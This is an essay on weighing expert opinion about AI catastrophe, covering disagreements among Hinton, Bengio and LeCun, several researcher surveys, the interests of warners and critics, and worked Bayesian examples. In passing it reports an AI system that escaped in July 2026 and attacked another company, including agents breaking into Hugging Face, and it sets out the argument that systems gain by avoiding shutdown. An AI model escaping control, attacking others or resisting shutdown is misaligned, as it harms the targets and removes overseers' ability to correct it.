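Deferring to the most eminent builders of AI can't settle how dangerous it is, because they disagree. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award for their work on deep learning, the method behind modern AI. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists their estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe as 10–20% for Hinton, 20% for Bengio and less than 0.01% for LeCun.

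The figures are less precise than they look. People define the catastrophe differently, some as extinction and others as a permanent loss of human control, and they revise their numbers. *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) quotes Hinton as saying between 10% and 50% in 2023. But LeCun's estimate would be far from the other two under any definition.

Hinton and Bengio are frightened of the deep learning they helped invent, and LeCun is not. Someone who had heard of only one of them might reasonably, but wrongly, conclude that the inventors all agree. Counting two against one does not help much. All three understand how neural networks learn, and they wrote a well-known review of the subject together in 2015, so their disagreement must come from something other than a difference in that knowledge.

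Much of the argument is about what a very intelligent system would do. Hinton argues that gaining more control and avoiding being switched off would help a system achieve almost any goal. LeCun replies that intelligence does not bring a desire to dominate, and that engineers will build in suitable goals and limits, improving them step by step as they did with aircraft. He also doubts that language models can reach human-level intelligence and favours a different design, which puts him in the group MacKenzie describes as supporters of a rival technology. Hinton left Google in 2023 and Bengio is a university professor, so neither is watching unreleased models from inside a leading company.

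These arguments are more useful to a listener than the awards. LeCun's comparison with aircraft, for instance, depends on early failures being small enough to learn from. That was true of aeroplanes, and engineers could also study the escape in July 2026. Hinton worries about a failure that would leave nobody able to make the next improvement. They disagree partly about how suddenly AI systems will become dangerous, and a listener can learn little about that from the three men's work on neural networks in the 1980s and 1990s.

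### Do less worried experts know less about safety?

Instrumental convergence is the idea that almost any goal gives a system reasons to acquire resources and preserve itself. It is central to most arguments that AI could escape control, yet many AI experts have barely heard of it. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, asked whether this unfamiliarity helps explain why some of them are unconcerned.

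Field emailed 1,090 people and received 111 responses (about 10%). Most of those he contacted had published at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, and about 100 were doctoral students. Respondents rated their familiarity with four ideas from machine learning and four from AI safety, then said how far they agreed with nine statements.

The answers fell into two clusters. Some experts regarded AI as a tool that people can control, and tended to agree that future systems will have no goals of their own and that people can always turn them off. Others expected advanced AI to act as an agent with a drive to preserve itself. The division was not complete, because 77% of the whole sample agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks and 43% agreed that people generally overstate those risks, so at least 20% must have agreed with both.

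About 63% of respondents had never heard of instrumental convergence or had heard only the name, while 21% knew it well or fairly well. (Field writes in the abstract that only 21% had heard of it, which understates their knowledge.) Respondents who knew more about it were less likely to think that catastrophic risks are overstated, but the correlation was −0.23, so familiarity accounts for only about 5% of the variation in opinion (the square of the correlation).

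The contrast looks sharper for scalable oversight, meaning methods for supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors. Of those familiar with it, 15% agreed that "we can always just turn off" a badly behaved AI, compared with 41% of the rest. But only 23% of the sample, about 25 people, were familiar with it, so the 15% is three or four people.

Field suggests that some scepticism comes from not knowing the research. Another explanation is that people who already worry about AI are more likely to study safety. This is hard to rule out with his sample, because most of its safety researchers came from a Cambridge fellowship on AI risk that he had taken part in. People who apply for such a fellowship are usually already concerned.

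There were very few of these safety researchers. Every average that Field reports for them is a whole number of sevenths, which suggests that there were only seven. They could still have produced most of the correlation. On a scale from 1 to 5, they averaged 1.57 for agreement that risks are overstated, compared with about 3.27 for everyone else, a difference of 1.7. Suppose that they averaged 3.5 for familiarity with instrumental convergence on Field's scale from 0 to 4, that everyone else averaged 1.1, and that the standard deviation was 1.3. These three familiarity figures are guesses that fit his percentages. If seven out of 87 people (the number who reached the last part of the survey) were safety researchers, and there was no link at all between knowledge and concern among the other 80, the correlation would be

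−(0.08 × 0.92 × 2.4 × 1.7) ÷ (1.3 × 1.19) ≈ −0.19,

where 1.19 is the standard deviation of the answers about overstated risks. That is most of the −0.23 that Field found. The calculation does not prove that knowledge makes no difference, but it shows that a few people who were selected for being worried could account for nearly all of the pattern.

Field's survey also included an experiment, which is a better test of cause and effect. He randomly assigned respondents to read one of four short texts. Three warned about the dangers of advanced technology, and the fourth was a magazine article about AI that did not mention existential risk. Concern rose slightly after reading, but not enough to rule out chance, and a vivid story about the near future had much the same effect as the ordinary article. If ignorance were the main reason for scepticism, the warnings should have raised concern more.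 But the texts took less than five minutes to read, and few people change their view of their own profession that quickly.

Two other findings suggest that knowledge and concern are not closely linked. The first comes from a much larger survey of AI researchers in 2023, which Katja Grace led and later defended in AI Impacts' *FAQ*. The *FAQ* reports that respondents who had thought little or very little about the effects of smarter-than-human machines gave a median chance of 5% for human extinction or something similar, the same as the whole sample. So people can worry about AI safety without having studied it. The second comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's two-month project, where the sceptics showed that studying AI safety does not always lead to worry.

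Even a strong correlation would not show who was right. People who can define the technical terms of astrology probably believe in it more often than people who cannot, because few unbelievers bother to learn them. Field's results are more useful as a reminder that AI research has many branches. He quotes the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy's observation that a software developer is not necessarily an expert on cybersecurity. A specialist in computer vision who calls the risk absurd may never have encountered the argument that it is real. A listener can find out by checking whether the specialist describes that argument accurately before rejecting it.

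### Two large surveys that seem to contradict each other

A few famous people can disagree completely, so it makes sense to ask AI researchers in general. The results of two large surveys appear to conflict. *Thousands of AI authors on the future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler, Stewart and colleagues, 2025) found that between 38% and 51% of researchers gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction. O'Donovan and colleagues, at University College London, found that only about 3% named existential risk as their greatest worry.

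| | Grace and colleagues | O'Donovan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Date of survey | 2023 | June–July 2024 |
| People invited | About 20,000 authors from six leading AI conferences and journals | 99,516 authors of recent AI preprints |
| Answers analysed | 2,778 | 4,260 |
| Share of those invited | 15% | 4.3% |
| Payment | About $50 | None |
| Type of question | Probability of extinction or a similar outcome | "What one thing most worries you about AI?" |
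| Main result | 38% to 51% gave at least 10%, depending on the wording | 3.4% gave an answer about existential risk |

O'Donovan and colleagues report a response rate of 7.6%, which counts everyone who started the survey. They analysed only completed surveys from people who had consented, and the rate for those is 4.3%.

A low response rate matters if the people who answer differ from those who don't. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) shows how large the effect can be. The audience at a Harvard event about AI risk answered a slightly altered version of one of Grace's questions, and their average was 50.5%, compared with 16.2% among the researchers in Grace's survey. The audience had chosen to spend time on the subject, but the changed wording and the two years between the surveys may also have contributed to the difference.

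Grace tried to prevent this kind of bias by inviting people to a survey on "the future of AI progress" without mentioning risk. About 95% of those who answered at least one question reached the end, so few can have quit in annoyance at the questions about extinction. Only about 10% said they were particularly interested in the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. AI safety enthusiasts may still have been keener to take part, but the median was the same among people who had hardly thought about the subject, which suggests that the enthusiasts did not produce the main result. O'Donovan and colleagues accept that some self-selection probably affected their own survey.

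The wording of the questions is a bigger problem. One of Grace's questions asked for the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Somebody who thinks people will survive but lose control of their future could answer 10% without expecting anyone to die. The median answer was 5%, but a minority gave very high figures that raised the average to 16.2%, and a headline could use either number.

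Small changes in a question can also produce inconsistent answers. In an earlier version of the survey, described in AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?*, the median chance of extinction or a similar outcome from AI was 5%. The median for such an outcome specifically because humans fail to control AI was 10%, although this is one case of the first outcome and so cannot be more likely. Different people had answered the two questions, and many answers were close to the line between 5% and 10%. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) lists such framing effects as a general weakness of expert surveys. It also warns that optimists about AI's potential may be overrepresented, because they are the ones who choose to work on it.

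The machine learning researcher Tim van Erven took part in Grace's survey and regretted it. He told Scientific American (*AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*) that the survey encouraged speculation about extinction without saying how extinction would happen. O'Donovan and colleagues complain that it treats AI researchers as if they had privileged knowledge of the future. Grace largely concedes this in the *FAQ*, saying there is little reason to think the forecasts are highly reliable. She thinks they are valuable because they refute the common claim that nobody who works in AI is worried about extinction. The survey does refute that claim, which is useful even if all its forecasts are wrong.

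### How one person can give both answers

The two results are compatible because the surveys asked different questions. A researcher might think there is a 10% chance that AI will cause human extinction by 2100, which comes to about 1.4% in the next decade if the risk is spread evenly over the years. She might also be almost certain that criminals will use AI to defraud people on a huge scale within a year or two, and have an elderly father who trusts anyone who calls. She can honestly answer "10%" when Grace asks for a probability and "misuse" when O'Donovan asks what worries her most.

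Her two answers might refer to the same event. Suppose she thinks most of the 10% comes from terrorists who use AI to design a pathogen. If she writes "bad people using it to make weapons", O'Donovan's team would count her answer under malicious use, which they define as intentional harm by criminals or members of the public. That category describes the cause of the harm but not how many people she expects to die.

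The 3% for existential risk also looks less like a dismissal when compared with the other results, because no worry dominated. The most common, malicious use, accounted for 10.6% of answers, followed by misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and jobs (7.1%). O'Donovan and colleagues had separate categories for alignment and control (4.0%), advanced AI (2.0%), unspecified safety fears (1.6%) and human disempowerment (1.0%). Together with existential risk, these come to at most 12%, because some answers fell into more than one category. That is slightly more than malicious use but still a small minority.

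The survey therefore doesn't show that the other 97% consider extinction unlikely, because the question was only about their greatest worry. An article by the same team comes close to drawing that conclusion in its title, *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI? Our survey suggests not*. The survey is good evidence that extinction is not most AI researchers' main worry, and Grace's figures cannot contradict that.

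About 87% of O'Donovan's respondents thought AI's benefits would outweigh or balance its risks, and only 9% thought the risks were greater. Someone can hold this view and still see a 10% chance of extinction, since people who fear very bad outcomes often see a chance of very good ones too. In Grace's survey, 59% of those who were pessimistic overall still gave an extremely good outcome at least a 5% chance.

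### Later surveys and the question of speed

Grace repeated her survey in 2024 and published the results in 2026. Alexander reports that over half of the 1,580 respondents gave extinction or similar disempowerment at least a 10% chance, and that 72% wanted more priority for AI safety research. In 2022, 48% had given an extremely bad outcome at least a 10% chance, while 25% had put the chance at zero. The questions differ, so the surveys do not prove that concern is rising, but they do show that a large share of AI researchers took the danger seriously before the events of 2026. Alexander thinks the numbers would be higher now. This is a guess, but a plausible one after an AI system escaped and attacked another company.

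Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reported on November 7 that more than half of the AI researchers in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. In O'Donovan's survey two years earlier, about four in ten disagreed that AI should advance as quickly as possible and 29% agreed, according to Tech Brew (2025). The difference may come from the questions rather than a large change of mind, since a researcher can oppose going as fast as possible without wanting to slow down, or want to slow the most advanced systems while speeding up AI for medicine. Before treating the new figure as the profession's view, a reader should check how many people answered, how the organisers found them and whether the question assumed that other countries would slow down too.

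That last detail would matter a good deal, because a researcher who favours a slowdown that China joins may oppose one that the United States undertakes alone. Researchers can also want to slow down for reasons unrelated to extinction, such as protecting jobs. A thousand AI researchers have little more authority than one on whether governments would agree to a slowdown and keep their word, unless some of them have also learned how governments behave.

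## Allowing for the interests of the warner and the critic

Some of the people calling for a slowdown run the companies that would have to slow down. *The men building AI want us to fear it* (Samrat X and Sharma, 2026) reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all said they agreed with Amodei's essay within days of its publication. Many commentators found this agreement between rivals suspicious. But people who dismiss the warnings often have money or a career at stake too, and a fair listener has to discount what both sides say in the same way.

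### What a company might gain by warning

Critics say that AI companies that warn of catastrophe may want to advertise the power of their products, distract people from the harm AI already does, or win rules that shut out rivals.

The advertising theory is that companies warn of catastrophe because a product powerful enough to destroy humanity also sounds capable of office work. Yann LeCun gave a version of it in May 2026, when he said "Don't listen to CEOs" and argued that they have a "vested interest" in making their products seem powerful (quoted in Angelo (2026), *An AI ‘godfather’ says CEOs hyping job loss are ‘extremely destructive’*). LeCun was talking mainly about forecasts of mass unemployment, and his explanation suits those better. An employer might well pay for software that replaces half the junior staff, but software that might kill people is harder to sell. Anthropic had a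 reason to impress investors in September, since it was planning to sell shares to the public, as Constantin notes. But AI shares fell that week, so the warnings were poor advertising, even if someone hoped they would raise the price.

The journalist Natasha Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, mentions the fall in share prices herself. She wonders whether the warnings are hype, but her main argument does not depend on what the executives believe. She calls talk of existential risk "a highly convenient way to not address the already known harms". She also finds the timing suspicious because the executives spoke just as people across the political spectrum were turning against data centres and AI in classrooms.

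Coxon's resignation explains the timing at least as well. In 2023, leading executives also signed a one-sentence statement about the risk of extinction. Opposition to data centres has grown since, so the tactic has not worked as a distraction. Lennard may still be right about the effect, because a legislature that spends a month on superintelligence has less time for data centres that pollute water. That is a good reason to protect time for present harms, but it doesn't affect how likely extinction is.

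In *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, published in October 2026, the science writer Philip Ball says he thinks the industry has set the terms of the whole debate. He says technology companies have cultivated a myth of brilliant men whose inventions nobody else can understand, so journalists seldom ask where an estimate like Hubinger's comes from. He recounts that when Hinton told the BBC's *Newsnight* that a figure above 10% was "not unreasonable", the presenter could only say "Wow". Hinton also told the BBC that "nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate", which an interviewer could have pursued.

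Ball's complaint about journalists is fair. His article's subtitle goes further and says that the industry imposed the story of AI destroying humanity. But Ball mentions the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, which came out in 2014, before OpenAI existed. The companies did not invent the idea, though they have given it far more publicity than a philosopher could.

The novelist and technology columnist Cory Doctorow, in *AI's big beasts aren't really scared of their products* (2026), gives the most detailed account of how warnings could help companies against their rivals. He argues that AI companies spend billions on each new model, but their customers can switch to a competitor almost for free. Many of OpenAI's best customers moved to Claude when Anthropic released a major update, for example. No company can therefore stop spending and collect its profits. The companies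 could agree not to compete, but antitrust law forbids that. Downloadable Chinese models, which Doctorow puts only four months behind, would also catch up. A government that was frightened enough might permit the agreement and keep the Chinese models out. Matthew Petti's *The 'AI safety' movement is making AI less safe* (2026), in Reason, makes the related complaint that fear of superintelligence is leading to decisions that make AI more consolidated and less transparent.

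A reader can test this theory against what the companies have asked for. Amodei's essay partly fits it. *Is AI safety a smokescreen?* (Legum, 2026) reports that Amodei wants the top companies to coordinate on safety standards and on limits to the pace of progress, which is close to the agreement Doctorow describes. But he also wants them to give outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have, which would burden Anthropic without helping it against start-ups. *Silicon Valley spooks the AI safety advocates* reports that in 2025 Anthropic was the only major AI company to endorse a Californian bill on safety reporting. The bill applied to large AI companies, so the endorsement is hard to explain as an attempt to crush small ones.

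Doctorow's theory is therefore a reason to read proposed rules closely and check who would pay for them and who would be exempt. Sincere campaigners may neglect this. In a discussion of the forum post *AI regulation is unsafe*, the AI researcher Richard Ngo said people who want regulation to prevent extinction had not thought much about how regulatory capture could make the danger worse.

### Alexander's reply

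In October 2026 the blogger Scott Alexander answered that all three stories are "clearly false". He argued that experts outside the big companies are just as worried as those inside, that company leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies, and that plots of this kind would be "incredibly dumb".

As evidence that outside experts are worried, Alexander cites Hinton, Bengio and the survey of 1,580 researchers, most of them academics with no company affiliation. This refutes the claim that only companies are worried. It doesn't quite show that outsiders are "just as concerned", because he gives no separate figure for company employees. He also writes that neither Hinton nor Bengio was affiliated with a major AI company, although Hinton worked at Google until he resigned.

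His evidence about Amodei is better. On October 27, 2013, Amodei debated strategy with Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest people to warn about superintelligence. The record runs to 62 pages. Amodei did not work in technology then, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic existed. In 2017, as an ordinary employee of OpenAI, he told a podcast that he worked mainly on safety and hoped that organisations building AI could be made to cooperate. He hired a former public-interest lawyer, Page Hedley, who proposed a coalition of AI companies that would eventually work with an international body like NATO. Hedley recalled that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, kept asking how this would help the company raise money and win.

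It is hard to believe that Amodei invented his fear in 2013 to help a company he founded eight years later. But someone can be sincerely afraid and still prefer, perhaps without noticing, the remedies that suit his business. Alexander's evidence is strong against the charge that Amodei invented his fear, but much weaker against the charge of this kind of bias.

The least convincing argument against a plot is that it would be stupid. The warnings provoked the president and coincided with a fall in share prices, and *Silicon Valley spooks the AI safety advocates* says a sophisticated strategy probably wouldn't make an enemy of the government. But companies often adopt strategies that backfire, so a bad result is only modest evidence that there was no plot.

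### Why worried people work in AI

Amodei's early record also raises a problem for the warnings. If he already feared superintelligence in 2013, he did not learn to fear it from Anthropic's models. Anthropic also recruited many people who had chosen to work on AI safety because they expected trouble. A safety team would therefore be full of worried people even if the danger were small.

Selection also works in the other direction. Some of the most frightened people refuse to work for an AI company, and people who find the danger absurd may be happy to build or invest in AI, so a company's staff as a whole could be more or less worried than the evidence warrants.

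An expert's change of mind is more informative than a view they already held when they entered the field, because self-selection is less likely to explain it. Hinton and Bengio worked on neural networks for decades before they became alarmed, so fear did not draw them into the field. A safety researcher who became less worried after years of studying the problem would deserve the same attention.

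People who fear AI but build it usually explain that somebody else would build it less carefully. Suppose, for illustration, that a founder thinks the chance of catastrophe is 12% if he stays out of the industry and 10% if he joins it. He can sincerely believe in a 10% risk and also believe that his company makes the world safer. The physicists on Franck's committee had likewise helped to build the weapon they warned about.

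But every company can give this answer, and if they all do, the race they fear speeds up. A commenter on *Scott Alexander reacts to OpenAI's latest post* accuses the AI safety community of creating the race, arguing that the companies then in front had all started out with a concern for safety and that ChatGPT had drawn billions of dollars into the field. Legum sees no real sign that Anthropic is slowing its own work. A sincere founder and a cynical one would probably both keep building, so Anthropic's continued building is weak evidence about whether Amodei means what he says. It is a better reason to doubt his judgement that Anthropic's participation helps, because acting on that belief has also made him very rich.

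### Warnings that cost the speaker something

People usually believe a statement more readily if the speaker loses by making it. Coxon had been at Anthropic for about four months, and employees receive no shares until they have stayed for six, according to Mills (2026), in *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*. Alexander thinks Coxon probably gave up millions of dollars. If Coxon had wanted only publicity, he could have waited two more months and had the shares as well.

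He still has interests of his own, though. He owns shares in OpenAI, so he would gain if talk of superintelligence raised the company's value. His posts also made him famous, which can lead to speaking invitations and jobs. These possible gains make his sacrifice less impressive but hardly cancel it, since he could not have known that his posts would get more than 150 million views.

Coxon also told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep ahead of its competitors. He feared that it would come under pressure to do so later, and he thought that "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China sometimes helped to justify pushing ahead. Resigning meant giving up money, which is good evidence that he believes the danger is serious, but it does not make his forecast more accurate.

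Hinton left Google in 2023 so that he could speak more freely about the dangers. He was 75 and had been there for a decade, so he probably gave up less than a mid-career researcher would have. Leaving did remove a reason to protect Google. He was also saying that his life's work might prove disastrous, which is perhaps more painful for a scientist than leaving a job. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024, refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, although the refusal could have cost him $2 million in shares. He now puts the chance that AI kills everyone at about 80%. His refusal makes it very likely that he means it, but not that 80% is a good estimate.

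Coxon's counterpart among the critics would be a safety researcher who gave up a well-paid post to say that the danger was exaggerated. Anyone persuaded by Coxon's sacrifice should find that researcher's equally persuasive.

### What the critics stand to gain

Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who called the warnings a "doom loop", is in charge of getting the American armed forces to adopt AI faster. A frightened public could slow that work down. He also helped lead the Pentagon's negotiations with Anthropic over limits on military use. Claims Journal reports that after the talks failed, the department declared Anthropic a threat to its supply chain, Anthropic sued, and by September the department had moved about 90% of its classified AI work to other suppliers. A warning from Anthropic's researchers supports the case for the kind of safeguards Michael had rejected. His years as an executive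 at Uber matter much less, since they give him no obvious stake in whether AI is dangerous.

Michael acknowledges some dangers. In June he said that the weaponisation of AI models was concerning (Stassis, 2026, *AI companies have a responsibility to safeguard models against exploitation*). In October, as a member of the president's AI task force, he threatened AI companies with export controls if they did not cooperate with the government (The Information, *Pentagon’s Emil Michael Vows Export Controls if AI Labs Don’t Cooperate*). The threat is hard to reconcile with his earlier confidence in the free market, though it fits his remark about engagement with the government.

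LeCun told people not to listen to chief executives two months after his company, Advanced Machine Intelligence (AMI), had raised $1.03 billion. Investors, including the chip makers Nvidia and Samsung, valued it at $3.5 billion before the new investment, according to Bloomberg Government's *Yann LeCun’s New AI Startup Raises $1 Billion in Seed Funding* (2026). AMI exists because LeCun thinks language models are a dead end. If Anthropic's language models are close to superintelligence, his investors have backed the wrong design. He also says that governments should regulate uses of AI and leave research alone, because otherwise "you create regulatory capture by big tech" (CFA Institute (2026)). That may be true, but AMI is a research company and would benefit from such a policy.

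However, LeCun deserves the defence that Alexander gives Amodei. The Next Web (2026) points out that he was already a vocal critic of language models while he worked at Meta, so he did not adopt the opinion to raise money. Meta was building such models at the time, and Handelsblatt's *The entire industry is digging the same trench* gives his attitude to them as one of his reasons for leaving. Anyone who thinks Amodei's early statements prove his sincerity should accept the same kind of evidence for LeCun.

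In a 2023 essay, the investor Marc Andreessen, whose firm has put money into many AI companies, compared the warnings to the campaign for Prohibition. Baptists wanted to ban alcohol because they thought it was sinful, while bootleggers wanted a ban because they could then sell alcohol illegally at a high price. In Andreessen's version, sincere safety campaigners are the Baptists and chief executives who ask for regulation are the bootleggers. Andreessen has an interest too, since strict rules could reduce the value of his investments. His comparison also doesn't show that the warnings are wrong, because the bootleggers' profits did not make alcohol any less harmful.

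A speaker's other positions can show whether an objection is sincere or merely convenient. According to *Contra Scott on AI safety and the race with China*, Alexander has accused critics of opposing safety rules while supporting the sale of advanced chips to China. Someone who says that safety rules would help China, but also wants to sell it the chips, needs to explain why the chips would help it less. The accusation only works against critics who hold both positions.

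None of these interests makes a claim false. Samrat X and Sharma say that the bosses of AI companies may be trying to fool everyone and that AI may also kill everyone, and both can be true. Likewise, LeCun may have a billion dollars riding on his opinion and still be right. A listener should rely less on the word of someone with an interest, but the interest doesn't make that person's argument any better or worse.

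### Putting numbers on a warning

The likelihood ratio, which Goldman applied to agreement between experts, also gives a way to decide how much to discount a single speaker. Here it is how probable a statement is if the danger is real, divided by how probable it is if not. A listener can combine it with an earlier opinion using Bayes' theorem:

odds after hearing the statement = odds before × likelihood ratio

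The odds are the chance that the danger is real divided by the chance that it is not. "Real" means that AI will cause a catastrophe unless people act to prevent it. The numbers that follow are illustrations, not estimates.

Suppose a listener starts with a 5% chance that the danger is real. The odds are 0.05 ÷ 0.95, or about 0.053.

- **An ordinary warning.** The head of an AI company warns of catastrophe. The listener thinks he would do so with probability 0.6 if the danger is real and 0.4 if it is not, since he might gain from warning in either case. The ratio is 1.5, the odds rise to 0.079, and the chance rises to 7.3%.
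- **A costly warning.** Suppose that the listener hears instead from a researcher who gave up a fortune in order to speak. Few people would do this even if the danger were real, so the probabilities are lower, at 0.3 and 0.06. But only their ratio matters, and it is 5. The chance rises from 5% to 20.8%.
- **A later dismissal.** An official whose job is to promote AI then says that there is nothing to fear. He would probably say so in any case, with probability 0.7 if the danger is real and 0.9 if it is not. The ratio is 0.78, and the chance falls from 20.8% to 17.0%.

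If a speaker would give the same warning whether or not the danger was real, the ratio is 1 and the listener stays at 5%. A selfish motive can therefore make a warning uninformative, but it cannot by itself make the warning evidence of safety. That would require the speaker to be more likely to warn when there was no danger. A cynic might claim that a company hides real hazards to avoid lawsuits and advertises imaginary ones, but would need evidence that it does. Likewise, an official's dismissal is no reason to be more afraid if the official would dismiss any warning.

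The answer depends heavily on where the listener starts:

| Chance before | After one ordinary warning | After one costly warning | After the costly warning and the dismissal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.5% | 4.8% | 3.8% |
| 5% | 7.3% | 20.8% | 17.0% |
| 20% | 27.3% | 55.6% | 49.3% |

Someone who starts at 1% and hears the warning made at a personal sacrifice ends up slightly less worried than someone who starts at 5% and hears nothing. Two people can therefore agree about Coxon's honesty and still disagree about how worried to be about AI.

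The result is also sensitive to the 0.06, the probability that a person like this would make the sacrifice even if there were no real danger. This is the hardest number to judge. If the researcher belonged to a group that was frightened before seeing an advanced model, 0.15 might be more realistic, which would make the ratio 2 and the chance 9.5%. If the researcher had been a sceptic for years, 0.03 might be better, which would make the ratio 10 and the chance 34.5%.

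Listeners also usually hear about whoever resigns, rather than following a researcher they chose in advance. Suppose a company has 1,000 employees, and each would resign in public with probability 0.3% if the danger is real and 0.06% if it is not. For any particular employee, the ratio is still 5. But the chance that at least one of them resigns is 95% if the danger is real and 45% if it is not, assuming they decide independently. Learning only that somebody resigned therefore has a ratio of about 2.1, which raises the listener's probability that the danger is real from 5% to 10%. The number of people who leave is more informative, if the listener knows roughly how many would have left anyway. Alexander says that dozens of people have left AI companies to raise the alarm, but he does not say how many employees stayed or how many left for other reasons.

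### Ten strangers or ten colleagues

The ratios of independent warnings multiply. Ten weak warnings, each with a ratio of 1.5, have a combined ratio of 1.5¹⁰, or about 58, which would raise the listener's probability from 5% to about 75%. But if ten colleagues all repeat the same evidence, the last nine add nothing, and the listener should stay at the 7.3% reached after the first.

Real groups are usually somewhere in between. Hubinger and Marks share an employer but do different jobs, and each could have spotted a mistake in the other's reasoning. If each colleague after the first adds a ratio of only 1.1, ten of them raise the listener's probability to 15.7%, far below 75%. Someone who hears many warnings should therefore put more effort into finding out where the speakers got their information than into counting them.

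It helps to ask what each person would have believed without the others. An engineer who studied the logs of an escaped AI system has evidence that a professor working from published theory does not have. If two professors formed their views from the same book, the second adds less evidence to the first, even if they have never met.

Dismissals also count for less when they aren't independent. Ten independent dismissals like the official's would cut a 5% chance to 0.4%, but ten officials repeating the same talking points would cut it only to 3.9%. Trump, Vance and Michael belong to one administration, and neither Vance nor Michael could easily contradict the president in public, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among three unconnected critics.

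### When to examine the argument instead

Once Goldman's listener in the parked car looks at the road, the speaker's honesty stops mattering. Likewise, anyone who can check the evidence behind a warning should do so, and then give the speaker's word little further weight. Otherwise they can easily count the same evidence twice, for example by becoming more worried because Hubinger is worried, and then again because of the experiments that worried him.

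A reader can evaluate LeCun's reasoning, for example, without knowing anything about AMI's finances. He told Handelsblatt that he does not see today's systems as dangerous because he does not consider them intelligent. This does not follow for cyberattacks. Computer viruses are not intelligent and have done a great deal of damage, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face broke into it whether or not they count as intelligent. His conclusion is more plausible for human extinction, which might require the kind of planning that he thinks language models cannot do, and a reader could then look at how well current models plan.

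Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, also have a clear interest. They run the AI company Mechanize, and begin by saying that critics accuse them of work that will destroy the world. But readers can check the complaint in their title, that no evidence could ever disprove the warnings, by asking what observation in the next few years would make a worried person less worried. In the Forecasting Research Institute's two-month project, worried people and sceptics did find questions of this kind, but they expected the answer to one of the best to close only about 5% of the gap between the two groups. The complaint is therefore too strong, though not baseless.

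Many listeners cannot follow the technical arguments and have to keep judging the speakers, but even they can stop once their remaining doubts about a speaker would not change what they do. In the earlier example of two safety measures, the $100 billion measure was worth adopting if the chance of catastrophe was above 0.1%. Every figure in the table above is higher than that, so a listener who accepts roughly those figures can support the measure without deciding whether Coxon was brave or Amodei is greedy. The $10 trillion measure was worth adopting only if the chance was above 10%. A listener who starts at 5% would stay below that threshold after an ordinary warning but rise above it after one that required a personal sacrifice. No government should spend $10 trillion because of one resignation, so a decision of that size has to be based on the evidence about AI itself.
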